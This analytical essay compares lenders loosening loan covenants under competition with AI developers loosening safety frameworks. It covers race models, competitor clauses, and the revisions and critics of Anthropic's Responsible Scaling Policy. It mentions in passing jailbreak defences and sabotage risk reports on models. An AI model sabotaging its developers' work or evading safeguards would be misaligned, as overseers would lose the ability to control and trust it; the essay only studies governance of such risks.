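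Marlow might owe 500 million to a hundred funds and have a 50 million credit line from three banks. After a bad quarter, the three banks could call the owner and agree on terms within days. The funds would have no vote on the waiver, but they might benefit if the banks made the owner put in money or cut costs. Berlin and colleagues concluded that covenants still constrained companies with such loans. In a 2017 version of the paper, they reported that this arrangement was more common in loans with non-bank lenders and in loans made after the financial crisis, when lenders had become more aware of how badly bargaining could go.

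This is a good defence of covenant-lite lending, since someone still runs the test. But it relies on the banks acting in ways that also help the funds. If Marlow's factories would fetch enough to repay the three banks even in a liquidation, the banks have little reason to spend time on Marlow's problems.

*Senior Lender Monitoring and Bankruptcy Inefficiency* finds that banks' behaviour depends on a company's liquidation value. It examines the move to springing covenants, which apply only once the borrower has drawn more than a set share of its credit line. It argues that these covenants may suit senior lenders in the short term but make bankruptcies slower and more costly for everyone, partly because other creditors feel shut out and raise more objections.

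### What private equity owners add

Marlow's owner arranges loans for many companies, so its lawyers know what each lender has accepted before, and a bank that annoys it may lose the job of arranging this loan and the next ten. InvestmentNews reports Moody's finding that private equity firms, also called sponsors, own almost three-quarters of the rated companies with covenant-lite loans. In GARP's *Moody's Loan Covenants Stronger but Still in the Weak Range*, Derek Gluckman, who leads Moody's work on covenants, described "endless demand, especially from sponsors and their counsels" for new weak points in contracts.

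Ivashina and Vallée (2019) read 1,240 credit agreements and found significantly weaker terms in loans that paid for private equity buyouts. Terms were also weaker where non-banks supplied more of the money. Almost every contract restricted the borrower in some way, but clauses that undid the restrictions were just as common. Ivashina and Vallée interpret this as sophisticated borrowers using complicated contracts to serve investors who want higher yields.

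Lenders seem to treat a private equity firm's reputation as a partial substitute for covenants at best. A firm that expects to borrow from the same funds next year may rescue a struggling company it owns even though no contract requires it to. But Ivashina and Vallée found that lenders charged modestly more for weak terms, and they would have charged nothing extra if they fully trusted that motive.

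### Competition reaches the remaining tests

The covenants on credit lines make the split between banks and funds defensible, but in April 2026 Moody's reported that lenders were loosening those too. Its analysts sampled more than a hundred leveraged loans from 2024 and 2025 and linked the loosening to lenders' efforts to win deals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dealmaking Competition Erodes Junk Loans' Last Line of Defense* (2026).

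Nearly half of credit lines with a maintenance covenant set the limit on debt above 8 times EBITDA. Wallstreetcn reports that 26 percent set it above 9 times and 11 percent at 10 times or more. The limits of 10 times or more were mainly in loans for buyouts and in loans that companies took out to pay their owners a dividend. In a sample from 2019 and 2020, limits had generally been between 4 and 7.35 times.

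Marlow's debt of 500 million and its original EBITDA of 100 million give an idea of what these limits mean.

| Limit on debt to EBITDA | EBITDA at which Marlow reaches the limit | Fall from 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83 million | 17% |
| 8 | 62.5 million | 37.5% |
| 10 | 50 million | 50% |
| 15 | 33 million | 67% |

Marlow's interest is 45 million a year. With a limit of 15, its profits would fail to cover the interest well before it breached the covenant, so a breach would give the banks little warning. Moody's analysts make a similar point about the high limits in their sample. The comparison with 2019 has a weakness, because a limit of 8 leaves plenty of room for a company that starts at 5 but very little for one that starts at 7. The rise in limits shows that lenders will now tolerate more debt, but not how much room each borrower has.

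The limit of 15 comes from private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies without a bank arranging and selling the loan. Moody's found limits that high in private deals with weak covenants, along with tests that applied only after the borrower had drawn half its credit line. In bank-arranged loans, the tests usually applied once the borrower had drawn 40 percent. Moody's expects competition from private lenders to keep loosening the tests in bank-arranged loans. The lawyers de la Bastide and Wagner write in *Covenant-Lite Loans* that loans with no maintenance covenant, once found mostly in the bank-arranged market, have become common in direct lending too.

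Some private lenders still use the quarterly test. *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026) reports, using figures from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey, that defaults on private loans nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2026, mostly because companies breached covenants rather than missed payments. Many private loans must therefore still have covenants tight enough for borrowers to breach.

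### The case that lenders gave up mostly false alarms

Griffin, Nini and Smith (2023), in *Losing Control?*, found that the share of American public companies reporting a covenant breach in a given year fell by about 70 percent between 1997 and 2019. The average loan had about 2.75 financial covenants in the late 1990s and just over 1.5 by 2016, when the tightest of them left the borrower about three times as much room as in the late 1990s. The three economists argue that most of the decline in breaches did little harm. Nini and Smith had no obvious reason to play down the loss of lenders' intervention, since they had helped to show that it tends to improve companies.

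Griffin and colleagues treat a covenant like a medical test, which can miss a sick patient or alarm a healthy one. They read companies' filings to see how each breach ended. They counted a company as in distress if its lenders raised the interest rate, reduced the loan, demanded repayment or forced it to sell assets or raise capital. They counted the breach as a false alarm if the lenders only granted a waiver. They counted a miss when a company went bankrupt within a year without having breached a covenant.

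More than half of all breaches were false alarms. The reported rates are roughly as follows per 1,000 companies per year, counting only new breaches.

| Per 1,000 companies | 1997–2003 | 2012–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| In distress | 54 | 18 |
| In distress, and in breach of a covenant | 39 | 9 |
| In distress, but missed | 15 | 9 |
| Healthy, but in breach of a covenant | 50 | 5 |

False alarms fell by about nine-tenths, which accounts for 61 percent of the decline in breaches. Another 25 percent came from fewer companies being in distress. Only the remaining 14 percent came from distress that would once have triggered a breach but no longer did.

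Breaches declined partly because covenants used better tests. Lenders used to base many covenants on balance-sheet measures such as net worth, but later moved to cash-flow measures, which distinguish more accurately between weak and healthy companies. The sample also shifted toward large companies, which have always had looser covenants. Companies in the smallest size group fell from about half the sample in 1997 to less than a tenth by 2019. Such changes among borrowers, lenders and loans, together with the fall in financial distress, explain about two-thirds of the decline in breaches.

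Griffin and colleagues also set out how a borrower and its lenders should choose a limit. They should make this sum as small as possible:

(share of healthy companies × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm) + (share of distressed companies × miss rate × cost of a miss)

A tighter limit produces more false alarms, in which a healthy company breaches the covenant, and fewer misses, in which a distressed one does not. A false alarm leads to lawyers' fees, takes up managers' time, and gives lenders a chance to demand concessions from a healthy borrower. After a miss, lenders recover less if the company later goes bankrupt. When distress is rare, most companies that breach a tight limit will be healthy, so the best limit becomes looser even if the harm from each false alarm and each miss has not changed.

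The total cost of the extra misses also looks small. Griffin and colleagues put the loss from all misses in 2012–2019 at about 0.14 percent of the money lent, when lenders earned an average margin of 1.9 percent. If bankruptcies rose to 10 percent, a level that risky companies have reached only in the worst downturns, the loss would be 0.75 percent.

On this reading, Alder and Birch helped both Marlow and the funds by dropping the quarterly test. Marlow would probably have failed it during a temporary slump, and a hundred funds would then have had to vote on a waiver that nearly all of them expected to grant.

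### Telling a better contract from a race

After 2011, covenants caught a smaller share of companies in real trouble, which should not have happened if lenders were only getting rid of false alarms. About 75 percent of distressed companies breached a covenant until 2011, but only about half did from 2012 to 2019. Larger borrowers and the other changes in the market explain more than half of that drop. Griffin and colleagues think the rest may reflect a period of low interest rates and plentiful credit, when lenders cared less about early warning. In February 2015 Jerome Powell, then a Federal Reserve governor, described loan terms as "highly favorable to borrowers", in remarks that Berlin and colleagues quote in a 2018 presentation.

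By this formula, given how often companies were in distress, the limits of 1997–2003 make sense if a miss cost nearly six times as much as a false alarm, while those of 2012–2019 make sense only if it cost less than twice as much. Part of that shift is reasonable, because renegotiation is expensive for a large company with scattered lenders. But even after accounting for observable changes in borrowers and lenders, Griffin and colleagues found that lenders had become markedly more willing to miss companies in distress.

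It is uncertain how much of the trend the changing mix of companies explains. An earlier abstract, *Losing Control*, stated that neither changes in the composition of public firms, nor institutional lenders, nor a greater supply of credit could explain it. The 2023 paper attributes most of the trend to the changing composition of firms and some of it to the greater supply of credit. The researchers may well have improved their method, but such a large change in their conclusion is reason for some caution.

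The false-alarm count is also imperfect because it can miss the good that covenants do. Managers who know a test is coming may cut a risky project to pass it, and no filing records the breach they avoided. A company that narrowly breaches a covenant and is frightened into repairing its finances before the lenders demand anything would count as a false alarm, even though the covenant had worked.

A larger difficulty is that the study covers companies with publicly traded shares, while most covenant-lite borrowers belong to private equity firms. Marlow would not be in the sample. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the general loosening they measured is separate from the rise of covenant-lite term loans. Their findings make the harmless explanation plausible for covenant-lite lending but don't establish it.

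Private credit provides a better test of the coordination argument. A private loan often has one lender or a handful, who can settle a waiver in a phone call. If scattered lenders were the main reason for dropping covenants, private lenders should have kept strict ones, and many did while they faced little competition. Debt limits as loose as 15 times EBITDA are hard to explain by the difficulty of getting a few lenders to agree, but a fund would have reason to accept them if it expected to lose the deal to a rival with a looser offer.

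Terms can also change within weeks while a bank is selling a single loan, even when the borrower and the kinds of buyer stay the same. In March 2026 investors were pulling money out of loan mutual funds and lenders had gained bargaining power. Miller (2026), in *Loan Covenant Trends April 2026*, found that all eight loans for which his firm had final scores became stricter on at least one term before the sale closed, which hadn't happened since September 2022. Arclin, a chemicals company borrowing 1.4 billion dollars, had to accept a cap on adjustments to its profit figure and new protections against deals that favour some lenders over others. Arclin's business can't have changed much in those weeks, so bargaining power is the more likely cause. But the changes Miller lists don't include the quarterly test of a maintenance covenant.

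The evidence suggests that until about 2011, lenders to public companies mostly removed tests that had been catching the wrong borrowers. After that, competition looks like a substantial cause of looser covenants, and the clearest sign of it is the high limits on credit lines and private loans.

The two innocent explanations for loosening covenants don't apply equally well to AI. A developer that amends its own safety framework has no group of lenders to consult, so it can't cite the difficulty of getting a hundred funds to agree. It can cite false alarms, and may sometimes be right, since an evaluation can flag a model that turns out to be harmless. Griffin and colleagues could check that claim for loans by counting the bankruptcies that covenants had missed. No one has a comparable record of failures for the most dangerous AI capabilities, and waiting for one to build up would defeat the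 purpose of the evaluation.

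## How competition among AI developers loosens their commitments

Alder, the invented bank, left the covenant out of its next bid because it had lost a deal to a rival with looser terms. AI developers compete for customers, researchers, investment and the lead in capability, rather than for a single contract. If a safeguard delays a model by three months, the developer could fall behind on all four. So it may loosen a promise it would gladly keep if its rivals were certain to keep theirs.

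### A race in which care costs time

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this incentive in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster.

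The teams want to avoid a disaster, but they also want to win. The three researchers use the term "enmity" for how strongly a team wants to win. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't mind who builds safe AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader chooses a level of care, s. The other team can overtake by being slightly more than 0.2 less careful, for an expected payoff of about s − 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − enmity). Overtaking has the higher payoff whenever s is greater than 0.2 ÷ enmity, so the leader loses the race if it is more careful than that. With an enmity of 1, the limit is 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance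 of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.4, and the leader can take full care only if enmity is 0.2 or less.

More teams and more hostility between them can make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so can more information about everyone's skill, because a team that knows a rival is close behind also knows that it could lose by being careful. The model describes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months, and a developer in second place could still cause harm. The model helps explain why the size of a developer's lead matters, but its numbers are not estimates of real risks.

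### A reasonable argument that fails when everyone uses it

In a hypothetical group of five developers, each developer's models have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe without safeguards and a 0.2 percent chance with them. If the five risks are independent and everyone keeps their safeguards, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.998⁵, or about 1.0 percent. The table shows what happens as developers drop their safeguards one by one.

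| Developers without safeguards | Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Points added by the latest to drop them | Rise relative to the risk before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 0.8 | 44% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 0.8 | 30% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 0.8 | 23% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.8 | 19% |

Each developer that drops its safeguards adds about 0.8 percentage points of risk. But the last one can argue that its own safeguards hardly change the 4.1 percent risk the world already faces. This argument from marginal risk becomes more persuasive as more developers accept it. If all five do, the total risk is nearly five times what it was when they all kept their safeguards.

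A developer can also use marginal risk to argue that it should stay in the race and keep its safeguards. Suppose the other four developers have dropped theirs. If the careful developer shut down, the total risk would fall only from 4.1 to 3.9 percent. If it stayed and published safety research that its rivals used, the research would need to cut each rival's risk from 1 percent to about 0.95 percent to offset the risk from its own models. That seems achievable. If it had dropped its safeguards too, the research would need to cut each rival's risk to about 0.75 percent, which is much harder. So a good argument for staying in the race may not justify loosening safeguards in order to stay.

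### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

A developer that includes a competitor clause in its commitments adopts this reasoning in advance. The equivalent for Marlow would be a covenant that lapsed once another packaging company borrowed without one.

METR recommended a clause of this kind when it introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) quotes the recommendation. Under the clause, a developer could continue scaling if it thought its rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

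Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception for extreme emergencies. Its example, which Williams and Freund quote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was of a reckless actor bringing on a catastrophe that AI would help defend against. Under that wording, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions to fight a danger but not merely to keep up with other companies.

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. In the March 2025 text, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was the marginal-risk argument that the increase in risk attributable to Anthropic would be small. If it did lower them, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and put significant effort into persuading the US government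 to regulate. This lobbying could begin after Anthropic lowered its safeguards, whereas METR had wanted developers to try lobbying before they loosened anything.

OpenAI added a clause of its own in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions:

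- It would first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed.
- It would acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because the rival must actually have released the system. The last two conditions are weak. In the invented case, one developer has dropped its safeguards and poses a risk of 1 percent. If "more protective" means better than that rival, another developer could let its own risk rise from 0.2 to 0.9 percent and still qualify. If the other four did so, the total would be 4.5 percent, close to the 4.9 percent for five developers with no safeguards. The condition on overall risk should prevent this only if OpenAI regards an increase of 0.7 points as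 meaningful, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

Other developers have accepted the marginal-risk argument in their frameworks, as the 2025 evaluation of those frameworks documented. But Anthropic went furthest in rewriting its policy to take account of competitors. In an appendix to version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, Anthropic described three situations in which its competitors' conduct would affect its own.

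If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This closely follows the race model, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument, it will match their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary. If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

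The appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay in a close race where even one competitor is careless or secretive, which is the situation Anthropic expects. Uncertainty about rivals used to favour keeping safeguards and now favours going ahead. The 2024 clause let Anthropic loosen its safeguards only if it had grounds to believe a rival was unsafe, while version 3.0 requires it to match its rivals only if it has strong evidence that all of them are safe. Karnofsky concedes that a developer can rarely know the state of its competitors' safeguards. He describes these commitments as a way to signal intentions, and doesn't think they solve a coordination problem.

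In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The addition, which Anthropic described as mostly a clarification, allows it to pause but doesn't require it to.

### What Anthropic dropped and what it added

The main commitment lost in version 3.0 was the pause. Under the March 2025 text, if a model needed stronger safeguards that Anthropic could not yet provide, the company could use interim measures offering the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause the training of any comparable model until adequate security was in place. Anthropic expected to rarely need the harshest steps.

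In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table summarises three of its four thresholds. Security Level 4, from a scale published by the research organisation RAND, would protect model weights against theft by states.

| Dangerous ability | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
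| Helping people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its existing safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams have not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams to make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend similar safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, with security near Level 4 |
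| Automating the work of top research teams, including AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour, publish the results | An argument that covers leading states, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals, with security near Level 4 |

Anthropic's own plans fall furthest short of its recommendations where the models would be most dangerous. It expects to meet the recommended standard for known weapons. For automated research, it hopes to lead the industry but will not guarantee safety on its own. Its existing protections remain in place, so it gave up only future restrictions.

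To compensate, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that it says are not hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The Risk Reports also cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, if those models pose significantly more risk than its public ones.

Anthropic has to disclose its use of the marginal-risk argument as well, whereas the five invented developers could all keep their reasoning private. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because of what rivals are doing, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and explain how that comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. But Anthropic set no level of total risk above which it could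 no longer use the argument.

### The defence and the objections

Anthropic described the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's sensible choice can leave everyone worse off. It said that if one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Unlike Alder, which changed its terms after losing a deal, Anthropic changed its terms because it expected to lose ground.

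Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and had helped METR develop the original idea, writes, however, that the revision was "first and foremost" about fixing design flaws. He thinks the old policy worked well when its goals were ambitious but achievable. It led Anthropic to build much stronger defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate on those defences, and he doubts that they would have done so without something very like the policy.

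The next level of safeguards was far more demanding, and most people understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without a pause, possibly for years, or restrictions with much the same effect. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, because any other finding would have been extremely damaging to the company. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, the pressure he describes is close to Hart's worry that a founder who would lose control after a success might disguise the success.

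Karnofsky does not think Anthropic would have persuaded anyone by pausing alone. It could no longer prove that certain risks were low, but it couldn't prove that they were high either, so others might have dismissed the pause as a false alarm. The pause might also have made it easier for rivals to raise money and hire. He also argues that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw, so a company that wants regulation may be more persuasive if it stays near the front.

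Karnofsky rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would prefer mutual restraint to mutual recklessness but neither can trust the other. He writes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma also gains when the other holds back, so whether the comparison fits depends on whether those companies would accept restraint if everyone else did. If they would, a trustworthy agreement among developers might be enough. But companies that think the danger is exaggerated have no reason to sign one, and only an outside authority could impose restraint on them. Karnofsky writes that he doesn't see the race as a coordination problem at all, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's official explanation.

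Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the pause commitment and honour it, which the company believed would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use the competitor clause when a pause was required, which would give it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer more disclosure. They preferred the third option, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely.

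But Williams and Freund also concluded that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts scrutiny, and perhaps the attention of regulators. Williams and Freund do not expect the same reaction to a report admitting that the risk is too high and explaining why the company is going ahead. They argue that Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain capability. Both would be relatively small burdens. They also say that if competition is really the obstacle, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

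In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the 2024 clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards only after a rival had passed a threshold or was about to, whereas version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross one first. He fears that pointing to less careful rivals will become a nearly universal excuse, and that when a company known for caution endorses the logic of a race, others will become less willing to make sacrifices. He also reproduces a comment by I.M.J. McInnis, who objects that Anthropic treats the lack of political will as a given. McInnis argues that developers help to create that will, and that Anthropic's chief executive has often spoken publicly against the possibility of a pause.

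Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause simply because its old policy required it. Oliver Habryka, one of the sharpest, called that policy unworkable and thought a pause for that reason would look like self-sabotage. The critics were angry mainly about whether Anthropic had misled people who relied on the promise.

### Was competition the cause?

In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic gave three reasons for the revision: ambiguous evaluations, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company could hardly achieve alone. Each of these could explain the weaker promise instead of competition. One way to separate their effects from that of competition is to ask what Anthropic would probably have done if it had faced the same difficulty with no rivals.

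Without rivals, a developer that lacked adequate security could wait until it had some. Anthropic cited RAND's statement that Security Level 5, the highest on its scale, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Waiting would not produce that help. But Anthropic's recommendations call for Level 4, so the quotation doesn't show that the safeguard it moved out of its own commitments was impossible. Karnofsky objected to such security mainly because of the time it would take. A pause of several years would do much less harm to a company that nobody could overtake, so competition is a large part of the security problem.

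Immature evaluations are a better independent explanation for some of the changes. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A monopolist would have had the same trouble and might well have replaced fixed lists of safeguards with a requirement to argue that a model is safe, as Anthropic did.

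But uncertainty didn't always lead Anthropic to loosen its commitments. In May 2025 it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. It later described the burden of those safeguards as reasonable. It changed the policy when it faced similar uncertainty about the next level, where precaution might have meant stopping. The main difference was how much Anthropic stood to lose by being cautious, and competition accounts for much of that loss.

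The absence of regulation is hard to separate from competition as a cause. A law that required the same safeguards of every developer would matter mainly because it would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of adopting them. According to Semafor, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

Some of the design flaws Karnofsky describes would have existed without any competitors. He worries that the old policy led to too much effort on protecting model weights and too little on ordinary security improvements that guard against many kinds of attack. That is a good reason to rewrite a list of safeguards, but a weaker reason to give up the commitment to stop when safeguards are inadequate.

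The comparison with a company that has no rivals is limited, because even that company would lose income by withholding a model. Profit and competition are different pressures, though they often work together. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* attributes the weakening of commitments across the industry to growing profit incentives. Investors could add to both pressures, since a developer that pauses may lose its next round of funding to a rival, as Karnofsky expects. There is no direct evidence that investors asked for version 3.0. Anthropic's planned share listing is also unlikely to have prompted the change, because Karnofsky began pressing for it in February 2025, but the listing may make a costly pause harder to choose in future.

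Nearly all the evidence about motives comes from people at Anthropic, and they don't entirely agree. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", while Karnofsky mainly cited the policy's design. A company might rather give either reason than admit that it wanted the revenue. On balance, competition looks like the main reason Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and weak evaluations explain much of the rest of the policy rewrite.

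### Whether rivals followed

If competition among developers works as it did between Alder and Birch, one company's looser terms should spread to others. There is some evidence that developers copy each other, but in the clearest cases they added commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. Some developers later followed Anthropic in adding filters against biological weapons. These steps delayed few products, so they are weak evidence of whether companies would copy a safeguard that caused long delays.

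OpenAI published its competitor clause six months after Anthropic widened its own, which suggests that one company's loosening may have prompted the other's. But METR had recommended such clauses in 2023, so both companies may have drawn on the same idea or responded separately to the same pressure. Two similar clauses are much weaker evidence than Becker and Ivashina's comparison of terms with flows of money across thousands of loans.

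The effect of version 3.0 is even less certain. Williams and Freund warned in March 2026 that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding the reports and goals Anthropic had added. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, states that when one developer weakens its standards, others face market incentives to follow. He rates voluntary commitments as failing on four of six criteria, but the ratings are his own judgements of the arrangements' design and don't measure whether other developers followed.

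Karnofsky would not expect many companies to follow another in dropping a pause commitment, because he believes no leading developer would have paused for long under such a policy anyway.

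## How promises are amended before they bind

Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause when it completely rewrote its safety framework, and many people noticed. Most amendments to safety frameworks are smaller, such as running tests less often or showing a report to fewer employees. Such changes aren't suspicious in themselves, because borrowers and lenders rewrite their contracts all the time, but a borrower, unlike a developer, has to ask the other party first.

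### How Marlow would change its covenant

Suppose, in the year before it lost its large customer, Marlow wants to borrow another $120 million for a factory that will earn nothing at first. The loan would raise its ratio of debt to EBITDA from 5.0 to 6.2 (620 ÷ 100), above the limit of 6.0, so the finance director calls the agent bank before signing anything.

She asks for a limit of 7.0 for the next four quarters. The agent sends her request to the lending group, along with a forecast for the factory. Changing a covenant usually requires the consent of lenders holding more than half the debt, while changing the interest rate, repayment date or collateral often requires the consent of every lender. The lenders ask for a fee of 0.25 percent of the existing loan, or 1.25 million, and insist that the limit return to 6.0 after a year. Marlow agrees, most of the lenders vote yes, and the new limit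 replaces the old one.

If most of the lenders vote no, the limit stays at 6.0. Marlow can then give up the factory, ask its owner for the money, or repay the whole loan by borrowing from a more lenient lender. The last option is realistic because most bank loans carry no penalty for early repayment, as Roberts and Sufi (2009) explain in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*.

### How often lenders agree, and what they get

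Roberts and Sufi followed 1,000 loan agreements that American public companies signed between 1996 and 2005. In about three-quarters of the loans whose outcome they could observe, the two sides changed the amount, the interest rate or the repayment date before the loan was due. For loans meant to last longer than a year, the share was over 90 percent. The first change came after 538 days on average, about 44 percent of the way through the loan's planned life.

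The changes were large. The average loan began with an interest margin of 1.62 percentage points, and a renegotiation moved the margin up or down by an average of 0.64 points. Fewer than 18 percent of renegotiations were connected to a covenant breach or a missed payment. More often, the borrower's prospects had changed, or credit had become cheaper or more expensive elsewhere. The number of lenders made little difference to whether a loan was renegotiated, but the average loan had only about nine lenders, far fewer than the hundred funds that might share Marlow's loan.

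Roberts and Sufi did not count amendments that changed only a covenant. Denis and Wang (2014) studied those in *Debt covenant renegotiations and creditor control rights*, using loans from 1996 to 2011. They found that borrowers and lenders often renegotiated covenants without any breach, mostly loosening them, and changed the limits substantially. How close the borrower was to its limit helped explain which covenants they changed. So in lending, it is normal to loosen a promise shortly before it would bind.

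Lenders almost always receive a fee for agreeing to an amendment, and often more than that if the borrower has weakened. Many contracts strengthen the lenders' bargaining position in advance with a pricing grid, which automatically raises the interest rate as the borrower's finances get worse. A typical grid adds a quarter of a percentage point when the ratio of debt to EBITDA rises by 0.5. A borrower who is already paying more under the grid has a reason to negotiate. Slides from the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2019) list the loss of this bargaining among the drawbacks of covenant-lite loans for lenders.

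If the borrower has become stronger, the lenders may make the concessions. If Birch were offering to refinance Marlow's loan with no covenant, Marlow's lenders would find it hard to refuse a limit of 7.0 or to charge much for it. Roberts and Sufi report that lenders themselves see competition as giving borrowers bargaining power. The need for consent therefore protects lenders least when credit is plentiful. Even then, each lender can weigh the request against the risk to its own money.

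### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including five times in 2026. Version 3.4, from July, was still the latest on 2 December, according to Anthropic. None of these revisions needed an outsider's consent. The table covers some of the main changes to what Anthropic must do, but not changes to the capability thresholds, and draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

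| Date | Earlier duty | Later duty |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test models at least every three months | Test after six months of accumulated improvements to a finished model |
| October 2024 | Have experts attack a Level 3 model's safeguards before anyone uses it | For staff and trusted users, rely on access controls and monitoring instead |
| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next level before developing models at the current one | Reconsider every threshold when upgrading safeguards |
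| May 2025 | Protect Level 3 models from theft by insiders, except highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state | Exclude all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state |
| April 2026 | No duty to commission an outside review at the trust's request | Commission one whenever the trust asks |
| July 2026 | Show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance | Show them to at least 200 employees |
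| July 2026 | No duty to disclose every redaction | Disclose that each redaction exists in the public version |

Before the October 2024 revision, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its policy and disclosed four shortcomings. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage might have required an update. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, it had not designed its tests to leave the promised sixfold safety margin.

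Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than a minimal risk. It responded to the missing techniques by changing its practice to track such gaps more carefully. For the other three failures, it changed the policy. It doubled the interval, clarified the passage about test tasks, and dropped the fixed margin because nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence. These changes may have been sensible, but a borrower that missed three covenants would not normally get to rewrite them by itself. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the list of failures, since it could have kept quiet about them.

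In March 2025, Anthropic removed its duty to define the tests for Level 4 before developing a Level 3 model. The duty would soon have applied, since Anthropic first used its Level 3 safeguards in May. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, so fixed levels added needless complexity. In the same revision, it added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research in two. These changes met part of the old duty, though thresholds are harder to apply without tests.

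Anthropic also took on new duties. In October 2024 it began requiring written reports on its models' capabilities and safeguards, with internal criticism and advice from outside experts. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, so it made this promise instead of relying on its own judgement that they had not.

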